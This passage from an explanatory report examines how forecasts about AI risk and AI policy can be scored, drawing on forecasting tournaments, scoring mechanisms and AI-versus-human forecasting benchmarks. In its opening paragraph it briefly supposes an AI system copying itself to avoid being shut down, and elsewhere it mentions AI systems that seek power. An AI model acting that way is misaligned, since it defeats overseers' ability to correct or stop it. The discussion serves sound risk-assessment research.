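The near-term question that FRI expected to bring the two sides closest together was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, but only to 1%, while the worried group's median would be 25%. FRI therefore expected even this question to close only about 5% of the gap between a sceptic and a worried participant in a typical pair.

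Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot coherently expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that raises it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. The two groups also wanted to know different things. The worried group's best questions tended to be about research on making AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways.

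Two of the results bear on the 90-day wait. Neither group's median estimate depended on whether the government required developers to test models before deployment. But on a question labelled "6 month pause", the worried group's median was 9% if the pause happened and about 22% if it didn't. Those figures do not show that a pause would more than halve the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants considered what an event would reveal about the world as well as what it would cause, and if people agreed to a pause, they would probably be more careful in other ways too.

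One of the most informative questions for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI, and one for the worried group was whether respected safety researchers would. These questions can be resolved, but they measure other people's opinions about the distant outcome rather than the outcome itself.

### Does near-term accuracy show whom to trust about 2100?

Resolved questions might also help by showing whose distant forecasts deserve trust. The Forecasting Research Institute checked this using its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates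 of long-term risks were all close to zero.

This tournament is a weak test of whether forecasting skill carries over to distant questions. The participants were about equally accurate, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups, and individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting no change or a continuation of the current trend. With so little difference in skill, a real relationship between short-term and long-term accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the tournament gives no support for trusting an adviser's forecast for 2050 because of their record on 2028.

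The results were slightly different for questions about AI. Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters by more. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. AI experts in the tournament were also much more worried about extinction, but their smaller errors on AI progress don't establish that they are right about that.

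That conclusion depends on a link between fast progress and catastrophe, which the two sides dispute. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, slightly more than the worried group's 88%. A sceptic who learns that this will happen sooner can still doubt that it will kill everyone. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute leave open how much to trust the 2100 forecasts of whichever side turns out to be right about 2030.

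### Does a frightening incident raise the risk or lower it?

Some indicators are hard to use because it isn't clear which way they point. The warning shot discussed earlier is one, since it would reveal danger but might also provoke a response. FRI had said that the worried group in its adversarial collaboration expected the risk to fall after such incidents, but the figures from that study are more mixed:

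| Question | Worried group: risk if it happens | Risk if not | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Warning shot" | 32% | 22% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| "Escalating warning shots" | 37% | 23% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| "Platform: Escalating warning shots" | 17% | 23% | 1.30% | 0.10% |

The worried group's median decreases on only one of the three questions. The group has eleven people, so a few answers could explain some of this, but a government could find support in the same study whether it planned to treat an incident as bad news or as good news.

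Whether a serious AI incident is good or bad news about the long-term outcome depends on how people respond to it. Suppose there is a 25% chance that powerful AI is hard to control, and that people have a 40% chance of losing control of it if it is and no chance if it isn't. Suppose also that a serious incident is 60% likely if AI is hard to control and 20% likely if it isn't. An incident then raises the probability that AI is hard to control to 50%, and the absence of one lowers it to 14%. If nobody responds, the risk of losing control is 20% after an incident and 5.7% without one. The incident is good news only if it provokes a response that cuts the 20% risk by more than 71%.

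Someone who initially saw a 1% chance that AI is hard to control would be more surprised by the incident, so the response would have to remove 83%. This could be why the sceptics' estimates rose on all three questions, even if they expected the same response as everyone else.

Question writers can reduce the ambiguity by asking about the response too. For the 90-day wait, they could ask about "a serious incident by 2028, followed within a year by a binding law" separately from "a serious incident by 2028, with no such law". Forecasters who agree about the danger but disagree about how governments would respond would then differ from each other in the probabilities they give these two events.

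### When people gain by moving the indicator

Once people have a reason to improve an indicator, it can stop predicting the outcome, a problem often known as Goodhart's law. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertisements. If the advertisements in past data were informative, people who clicked were probably interested in the product and more likely to buy it. Clickbait can attract as many clicks without making anyone more interested, so the old link between clicks and sales would overstate the value of clickbait. Similarly, when teachers prepare pupils for a particular test, scores rise by more than the skills the test was supposed to measure.

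The register of flaws would be vulnerable to this. In the earlier example, the adviser gave a 30% chance that it would list a severe flaw, and an empty register would lower the estimated risk of losing control from 20% to 11%. Now suppose that the government fines developers for severe flaws, and that in two out of three cases where the agency would have listed a severe flaw, developers persuade it to class the flaw as minor. The chance of a listing falls from 30% to 10%, although the models are as dangerous as before. An empty register should now lower the estimate only to 18%, because the agency may have classed a severe flaw as minor. The question's value, measured by squared changes, falls from 11% of the maximum to 3%. A government that didn't notice the change in behaviour would still estimate the risk at 11% after seeing an empty register.

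Athey and colleagues suggest using several measures, since clickbait may attract clicks but is less likely to keep people on the seller's website. A government could similarly compare the register with tests by independent evaluators and with incidents reported after release. Using several measures helps less if developers can influence all of them, so the set should include some that nobody profits from influencing.

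### The case for imperfect indicators

A defender of indicators can accept all these problems and still point out that advice that ignores indicators also depends on a link between near-term events and distant outcomes. An adviser who writes that the wait "will give researchers time to fix problems" assumes that fixing those problems will affect the distant outcome, but doesn't say how much. If the adviser writes the assumption as a pair of conditional probabilities, a critic can say which number is wrong.

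Value-of-information theory also supports using indicators, because a forecaster who interprets an indicator correctly can never expect a worse score from learning its result. This doesn't hold when the indicator is misinterpreted, as in CAST, where patients would have been safer if their doctors had ignored the irregular beats.

Using several indicators makes such mistakes less likely, because some can capture effects that others miss. In the example where the wait halved the chance of an accident but raised the overall risk, a second indicator tracking whether a less careful foreign rival had taken the lead could have revealed the problem. Several answers together can also shift people's forecasts much more than one, as the four warning signs did in the conditional-tree study. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about combinations, so their 5% figure is for a single question, and a set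 of questions might close more of the gap.

Revising the estimates matters as much as the number of indicators. After one quarter, GAIN's surrogate index suggested that the programme barely worked, but five more quarters of data brought the estimate close to the true effect. A government that imposed the wait could write down in advance how each indicator would change its estimate, then review both the estimates and the links every year. Frequent reviews seem wise, because AI passed within three years milestones to which superforecasters had given about a 10% chance. Researchers could eventually check GAIN's estimates against the actual outcome, however. An adviser who revises a forecast for 2050 can show within a few years that they responded to the evidence as promised, but not that the forecast was good.

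## Can a forecast be scored when its question never resolves?

A forecast about 2050 can eventually be checked, but a forecast of the causal effect of the 90-day wait never can, because we can't observe both what happens with the wait and what happens without it. Indicators replace the missing outcome with an event that can be observed sooner. Other methods replace it with somebody's judgement, so forecasters score well by predicting what other well-informed people think or will come to think.

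### Predicting another team's forecasts

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, split forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer they come to the other team's median forecast. Since the score doesn't depend on a real outcome, the organisers can ask directly about causal effects, such as how many people would die if the government introduced a policy immediately and nothing else changed.

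It isn't obvious why this would reward careful thought. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie are estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same number, they can win only by doing it too.

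The second condition is doubtful for strategic questions. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the two sides hardly changed their views after weeks of work.

Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything the other team won't know. Karger and colleagues give the example of an article in a language that few people read. Their remedy is to use large teams that share information. If each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But if each has a 0.1% chance of thinking of a particular original argument, there is a 95% chance that none of them will. Reciprocal scoring therefore discourages original arguments, which may be what a government most wants from an adviser.

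In their first study, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and asked them ten questions about 30 June 2021, on subjects such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. Errors are given in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, and lower is better.

| Group | How to win a prize | Median error, best guesses | Median error, full range of forecasts |
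|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | Be close to the real outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Be close to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | Be close to the real outcome | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring on people's best guesses, but somewhat worse when the comparison included how widely they spread their forecasts (p = .03). However, the panel whose forecasts they were trying to predict was made up of superforecasters who were competing to predict the real outcomes. The study therefore doesn't show that two teams would do as well if they had only each other's forecasts to predict.

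The second study did use two such teams, each with about a dozen highly accurate forecasters. In August 2020 they estimated how many Americans would die of Covid that year, first as things stood and then under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved had a correlation of 0.83. The exercise took two weeks, and both that speed and the teams' agreement would be useful to a government.

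Despite this agreement, the forecasts of deaths were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but about 379,000 people died. For 2021 the forecasters expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly three times as many people had died by the end of September. The ranking of policies could still be right, but the estimates of lives saved were probably too low, because a worse epidemic leaves more deaths to prevent. Later research supported the teams' view that banning large gatherings did relatively little, but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their study was stricter than most real ones.

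Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they estimated the average difference at only 15%. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose extending the method to judge which questions are informative, which explanations are insightful and which policies would reduce risk most.

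### Markets that close at a random moment

In reciprocal scoring, the other team knows about as much as the forecaster does. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, instead score people against someone who knows more. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. A trader who moved the forecast from p to q receives

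r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Under the formula, a trader who raises the forecast from 20% to 30% scores +0.08 if the last forecast is 40% and −0.08 if it is 10%. The organiser converts these scores into money. The last few traders receive a flat fee instead, because too little new evidence arrives after their forecasts.

Honest reporting is an equilibrium in this market. If everyone else is honest, the last trader will know everything you know and more. You can't predict which way the extra evidence will move the forecast, so your best guess of the last forecast is your own current belief, and you maximise your expected payment by reporting it.

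A trader who raises the forecast earns more if the last forecast is higher, so they might exaggerate to try to pull it up. Later traders with independent evidence weaken this incentive. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a limit on how far a false report can pull the expected last forecast, and each additional trader with independent evidence shrinks that limit by a constant factor. If the factor is 0.9, 44 such traders reduce the limit to 1% of its original size. An organiser who wanted to score 100 traders on average and pay another 44 a flat fee would close the market with probability 1/144 after each forecast.

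The limit shrinks because so much independent evidence would leave the last trader almost certain of the answer. The method is therefore best suited to questions that the traders could nearly settle by pooling what they know. Nobody has that kind of evidence about whether people will lose control of powerful AI before 2050, and adding more traders wouldn't create it. Traders who have all read the same reports don't have independent evidence either. Many copies of one AI model would bring little more evidence to a market than a single copy would.

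The proof also doesn't show that traders will report honestly, because other equilibria exist. Traders might all repeat the existing forecast, although they would earn nothing, or all swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". Srinivasan and colleagues leave tests with real traders to future work.

They also assume that traders start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) consider two groups with different starting beliefs. If the last trader comes from the first group and dismisses the second group's forecasts, everyone in the second group is paid according to a view they reject, so they would do better to predict the first group's view than to report their own. Brown and McCormick conclude that the market does not generally reward truthful reporting in this case, and the dispute over AI risk fits the case quite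 well. Brown and McCormick also worry about the assumption that traders don't care what the answer is. AI companies would care a lot about a market that advised a government on the 90-day wait. If trading were anonymous, one company could also pose as many traders, and the later forecasts might then contain no independent evidence.

A simpler design pays traders according to the market's own price at a closing time they don't know. Traders might then bet only on what others will bet, and the price would lose any connection to the question. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, suggest that traders will instead bet on what they think the answer is, since the question's content is the only thing they can all expect each other to notice. They compare this with the stock market, where prices tend to follow companies' performance although no final event reveals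 what a share is worth. The comparison is imperfect because a share, unlike a contract in this kind of market, gives its owner a claim on a company's profits.

Their own experiment had only six participants. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving information markets* (2020) reported a later experiment in which such markets were practically as accurate on average as ordinary ones. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show what would happen with large sums at stake and traders who wanted a particular answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical, describing such a market as a bubble with no fundamental value. It also dismisses one apparent success, in which a market correctly predicted 75% of the results when researchers repeated earlier studies. The organisers decided to settle the market on its final prices because the repeat studies were taking so long,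 but the traders believed they were betting on the real results.

### Asking a panel to decide

Another way to get an answer is to appoint a panel to give one. For the 90-day wait, the question might be "On 1 July 2032, by how many percentage points will these five researchers say the wait changed the risk of losing control of AI before 2050?" Forecasters predict the panel's median answer and are scored in 2032 on the squared difference between their prediction and that median. The panel still can't observe the world without the wait, but it will have seen several years of test results, accidents and attempts to evade the law.

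Some forecasters have proposed a standing panel, or "resolution council", for questions that are too vague to resolve by a fixed rule. A council could decide whether a flaw was severe, regardless of how the agency had classified it. It could also judge whether a small laboratory could have built a certain AI system by 2030, even if none had tried.

Giving a council this discretion makes its verdicts harder to predict. *Systematizing Epistemics* compares a speed limit, which a camera can enforce, with a ban on "unsafe" driving, which requires judgement. Clear rules are predictable but fragile. A council could count the refusals of medical treatment that the rule for "administrative disempowerment" leaves out, but forecasters would have to guess whether the council would do so.

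Panel members might also have a bias or follow a fashion, and forecasters would then get better scores by predicting that bias or fashion. The score means little unless the members are competent, are still available in 2032, and cannot be influenced by the forecasters they score.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams raise a different objection to a similar scheme, in which a market of experts settles a larger market. They ask why you need the larger market if you already know who the experts are. One answer is that it could save money, because the experts wouldn't have to study every question. A government with 200 questions could collect forecasts on all of them, then have the panel study ten chosen at random. Forecasters wouldn't know which ten, so they would have a reason to take every question seriously.

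### Scientific markets that never settle

Panels are hardest to choose in young fields, where people disagree about who the experts are. Klett (November 2026), in *A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science*, makes this objection to Robin Hanson's older suggestion that scientific bets should settle once scientists reach a consensus. Under Klett's proposal, contracts on ideas never settle, but separate markets on experiments do.

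Suppose the idea is that 90 days of testing finds serious flaws in AI models that 14 days would miss. A researcher plants flaws in several models, has teams search for them, and opens a market on how many more the longer search will find. The researcher learns the result first and may trade on it, but must take their profits as options on the idea contract, in a direction they committed to before the experiment. If the longer search does much better, they receive call options, which gain value when the idea's price rises. If it doesn't, they receive put options, which gain value when the price falls.

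The options would be worth little if later experiments contradicted the result, so the researcher has a reason to be careful. Dealers who sell call options would buy the idea contract to protect themselves against a rise, which would push up its price. Traders who expect more experiments to support the idea could buy in advance. Klett therefore describes the fair price as "the expected direction of future evidence".

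Experiments have real results, so these markets have a link to the world that reciprocal scoring lacks. The markets could price some of the factual assumptions behind a strategy, but not the strategy itself, since nobody can run an experiment on whether to impose the wait. But the idea's price would also depend on which experiments people chose to run, and a company that wanted a particular answer could fund many experiments likely to favour it. Even honest experiments could mislead if they shared a weakness. Researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, so their results might agree and still reveal little about flaws that arise in training. Klett's proposal is a sketch, with no trial or proof that the incentives would work.

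### When both teams make the same mistake

All these methods measure agreement with somebody's informed judgement, or with what a market expects later evidence to favour. They can mislead even if everyone is honest and works hard. Suppose two teams are estimating the chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 if the government imposes the 90-day wait. Both assume developers will obey the law. Team A's median is 20% and Team B's is 22%. In fact, developers will avoid the wait by calling their new models minor updates, and the true chance is 40%. One member of Team A realises this.

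| What the forecast is compared with | Score for saying 20% | Score for saying 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Team B's median of 22% | 0.0004 | 0.0324 |
| A 2032 panel that has learned of the evasion and says 40% | 0.04 | 0 |
| Whether an accident happens (expected Brier score) | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Reciprocal scoring penalises the one person who is right, while the organisers see two teams that agree almost perfectly. A self-resolving market would have the same problem if later traders dismissed the dissenter's forecast as a mistake. A dissenter who moved the forecast from 20% to 40% would lose money if later traders brought it back to 21% and it ended there. The panel rewards the right answer here because evidence of the evasion came out before the panel met.

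Agreement is a fair substitute for the truth under conditions that can be stated exactly. Let p be the forecast, r the evaluator's probability, and Y the outcome, which is 1 or 0. If the evaluator knows everything the forecaster knew and r is the right probability given all the evidence, then on average

(p − Y)² = (p − r)² + (r − Y)²

The last term is the same for every forecaster, so scoring people against the evaluator ranks them in the same order, on average, as scoring them against the real outcome. In the example, 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28. Random errors by the evaluator do little harm, because they add about the same amount to everyone's expected score. Systematic errors do much more harm, because forecasters who share them score better than those who don't.

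Choosing teams with different backgrounds makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. If the tournament's organisers had scored each group only against the other, they might have missed both errors.

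Organisers can look for such errors by adding questions that do resolve and depend on the same assumptions. For the wait, they could ask whether, by the end of 2028, the agency will penalise any developer for passing off a new model as a minor update. The Covid study had such a check in the official death count, which showed within months that the forecasters had been too optimistic about the epidemic, even though the two teams largely agreed on what to do about it.

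## How accurate are people and AI systems at these forecasts?

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. There is much less evidence about the forecasts needed for strategy, which are conditional on a choice and often concern events years away.

### Professionals against bots

The newest evidence comes from contests that Metaculus runs between AI forecasting bots and ten of its professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be luck (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

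In the spring contest, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so it did not favour bots that had been lucky on the shared ones. The professionals did better on 64% of the shared questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37.

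Individual professionals still have an edge over bots, although only four of the ten beat every bot in the summer contest, compared with nine in the spring. Adding more bots to an average eventually stops helping. A team of all 274 summer bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a government might do worse by consulting every AI adviser it can find than by consulting a few good ones.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August in a separate Metaculus competition open to everyone. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

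### The dispute over ForecastBench

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from datasets such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems had matched superforecasters on the dataset questions by May. By July a Cassi AI system that combines forecasts from several models also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. The institute considers the market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events.

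The overall accuracy of Cassi's system did not differ significantly from that of the superforecasters (p = 0.41), and neither did that of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). The test could have missed a modest difference, so this doesn't prove that they are equally accurate. The result came sooner than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead and extrapolated parity to November 2026.

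In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected that the AI systems were being compared with old human forecasts. It said the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update, although research shows that teams do better. It also said that some of the supposedly harder questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, could be answered from sports databases and climate records.

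The superforecasters and the latest models have answered none of the same questions, so their raw scores aren't comparable. On market questions, the benchmark adjusts for this by subtracting the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. Dominus (2026) makes this comparison in *The Copier Line*, an analysis posted on a forum. On the 57 of their market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a lead of 0.0173. Cassi's system led the market by 0.0220 on its own questions. This comparison understates what Cassi's system achieved if markets were more accurate in 2026 than in 2024, and overstates it if they were less accurate.

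The Metaculus contests avoid this problem because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In July, Good Judgment cited those contests as evidence that the professionals lead "by a large margin", but the spring and summer results no longer support that claim.

### How much comes from the market price?

Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged. The figures below are from August 2026 and use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 50.

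| Forecasts | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Market price that forecasters saw | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The test used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the price the forecasters were shown. This makes it somewhat harsher than Dominus's description of the result as losing to the price they were shown. Against that older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard still did no better than someone who copied it.

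Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the tests, so they are less likely to have stood out by chance among the 527 entries. The best AI system probably adds some information to the market price, about as much as the superforecasters did.

Market prices set a high standard for accuracy. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance would occur. However, the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, and strategic questions are often consequential.

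These questions also rarely have a market price. There is no busy market on what would follow from a 90-day wait, so an AI adviser would have to make its forecast without one. ForecastBench's baseline models did barely better than always answering 50% when they weren't given a market price. They lacked the research tools of the top systems, which would surely do better. Still, a score earned with access to a market price gives a government little evidence of how well an adviser would do without one.

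### Forecasting what a policy will change

Nobody needs to compare options to forecast Tesla's deliveries. Few studies have tested AI systems on forecasts of what a decision would change.

*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests similar forecasts on Weibo, a Chinese social network whose users can attach corrective notes to posts. Weibo announced five changes to the scheme between 2023 and 2025, including paying 5 to 50 yuan for eligible approved notes. For each change, four AI models and 12 people familiar with the scheme predicted whether four measures, such as the number of notes submitted, would rise, fall or stay about the same. They made separate predictions for the first two weeks and for days 29 to 90, giving 40 questions in total.

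| Forecaster | First two weeks | Days 29–90 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.0% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 56.7% | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| People (average of 12) | 51.2% | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 53.3% | 25.0% | 39.2% |

The 40 questions concern only five decisions, so a forecaster who misjudged one decision could get eight answers wrong. This makes GPT-6 Astra's lead less impressive than it looks beside the 40% that always answering "rise" would have scored. GPT-6 Astra was also released after all five changes, so its training data may have included accounts of what followed. The test materials gave the people no such accounts, though they knew the scheme and might have remembered what happened.

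The correct answers also don't show what the changes caused. Fan and colleagues projected activity forward from the period before each change and counted a rise or fall if the actual figure differed from the projection by more than 20%, so anything else that happened at the time would affect the result. One of the five changes was only an update to Weibo's description of its rules, yet two of the four measures fell over both periods after it. A forecaster who reasonably expected the update to make no difference would have lost marks.

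Models can predict the direction of a change without predicting the course of events. When they guided simulations of daily activity after each change, the average correlations between simulated and actual activity ranged from −0.10 to 0.16.

### Why experiments are a better test

A forecaster can get excellent scores on conditional questions without knowing what causes what. Suppose an agency imposes the 90-day wait only on developers with poor safety records, and this halves their chance of an accident over the next year from 24% to 12%. Other developers have a 6% chance. A forecaster who says 12% for developers under the wait and 6% for the others will get the best expected Brier score. They could have taken both numbers from past accident rates while believing that the wait does nothing, or even that it causes accidents. The observed difference mixes two things:

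difference between the groups = effect of the wait + difference that would have existed anyway

Here that is 6 = −12 + 18 percentage points. Suppose instead that the agency takes equal numbers of both kinds of developer and tosses a coin to decide which developers must wait. If the wait halves everyone's risk, the average risk is 7.5% with the wait and 15% without it. The coin toss makes the last term zero on average, so the expected difference of −7.5 points is all due to the wait. To predict that difference, a forecaster needs an accurate belief about the wait's effect. That belief could come from a theory or from remembering similar experiments.

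AI systems have done well at predicting survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and compare their answers. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments with 476 effects and 105,165 American participants. They had GPT-4, a model from 2023, simulate the answers of people in each group, then compared the simulated groups. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as that of human forecasters. The correlation stayed high for studies that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended, so memory can't explain the result.

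Other studies had similar results. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4's forecasts for one large experiment had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts. *The AI interviewer* cites Chen and colleagues' finding that language models predicted about 78% of results correctly across 276 field experiments in economics. Field experiments are closer to policy because they usually measure what people do in ordinary life.

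Predicted effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size. If every predicted effect were exactly twice the real one, the correlation would be 1. Language models tend to overestimate effects in social science. The size matters because a government might accept a delay that cut the risk of an accident by ten percentage points but not one that cut it by two.

### Predicting machine-learning experiments

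Machine learning allows an even cleaner test, because researchers can train a model both with and without a change and see both results. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three AI models propose and make 288 changes to programs for tasks such as identifying dog breeds. Five models predicted the new scores. Half of the changes were meant to make the results worse, so a forecaster couldn't do well by always expecting improvement.

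Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate. It predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes, and its predictions shared 49% of their variation with the results (an R² of 0.49). Kimi K3, the least accurate of the five, predicted the right direction for 69% and had an R² of 0.13. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for spotting toxic comments but 0.39 for dog breeds, so even a good average may be of little use in judging how accurate a model will be on an unfamiliar problem.

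Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. For every unit of actual change, Opus 5.5's prediction rose by only 0.61 units. But we should expect this from any forecaster with incomplete knowledge, because sensible predictions are closer to the average than the most extreme results are. Someone deciding which change to try sees the prediction first and wants to know what result to expect. The slope in that direction is the R² divided by the published slope, or 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80, so a predicted gain of one unit went with an actual gain of only about 0.8 units. The same calculation gives about 0.6 for Kimi K3. For a decision-maker, these predictions were too extreme, much like the ones in social science.

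The models' forecasts for their own ideas were no more optimistic than other models' forecasts for the same ideas, with an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations. This is reassuring for anyone who wants an AI adviser to forecast the effects of its own proposals, although these models had no incentive to get their ideas chosen.

All these experiments have many close precedents and give results quickly, unlike a national law on AI. But an agency could randomise parts of the policy, such as whether less powerful models face a wait of 30 or 90 days. It could then score an adviser's forecast of how many more flaws developers find during the longer wait.

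### Five years and more

None of these contests has tested forecasts over a five-year horizon. ForecastBench's superforecasters answered in July 2024, so their forecasts are less than two and a half years old. The tournament in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers only about three years so far. The million forecasts that EconoTimes describes have horizons from hours to years, but an average over all of them could hide poor accuracy at the longest horizons.

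No current AI model is old enough to have a five-year forecasting record, and by the time one does, people will probably have replaced it. Testing today's models on questions from 2020 is a poor substitute, because they may have learned the answers in training. A company could build a record for its method while replacing the models inside it, but users would then have to assume that the method works equally well with each new model.

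A forecaster with a good short-term record can also be making errors that become serious over decades. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 4% a year, and the forecaster thinks it is 2%. On a one-year question, this error adds only 0.0004 to their expected Brier score, too little to notice. If the yearly chance stays constant, the risk over 25 years is 64%, but the forecaster will say 40%. The error then adds about 0.06 to their expected score, roughly 150 times as much.

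### Do the forecasts fit together?

People can check immediately whether distant forecasts obey the laws of probability. Suppose an adviser thinks the law requiring the 90-day wait has a 50% chance of being in force in 2030. They put the chance of a serious accident that year at 10% with the law and 30% without it. Averaging the two gives an overall chance of 20%. If the adviser separately puts the overall chance at 30%, at least one of their estimates must be wrong.

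Such inconsistency has a definite cost. The adviser's answers imply a 5% chance of an accident with the law in force and a 15% chance of one without it. These should add up to the chance of any accident, but they fall ten percentage points short. Spreading the correction equally over the three forecasts gives a consistent set:

| Event in 2030 | Adviser's forecast | Consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|
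| Accident with the law in force | 5% | 8.3% |
| Accident without the law | 15% | 18.3% |
| Any accident | 30% | 26.7% |

The consistent forecasts have a total Brier score 0.0033 lower whatever happens. For any set of forecasts that breaks the laws of probability, there is a consistent set that scores better whatever happens, so an adviser who wants a good score has no reason to keep the inconsistent one.

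Even skilled forecasters made such mistakes in the conditional-tree study. De Neufville writes that AI systems now understand that probabilities add to 100%. Keeping conditional forecasts consistent across separate conversations is harder, and the headline scores from ForecastBench and Metaculus don't measure this consistency because they grade each answer separately.

A government could run the check itself by asking an AI adviser the three questions about the law and accidents in separate conversations, repeating this with hundreds of similar sets, and measuring how inconsistent the answers are. Large inconsistencies would give the government a reason to distrust the adviser's forecasts for 2050 without waiting until then. Small ones would be weaker evidence in the adviser's favour, because an adviser that knew nothing about accidents could pass perfectly by putting the chance of one at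 10% with the law, without it and overall.

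## How does a decision market work?

A decision market gets its conditional forecasts from the prices of contracts that people trade. The idea comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University.

### From contracts to conditional probabilities

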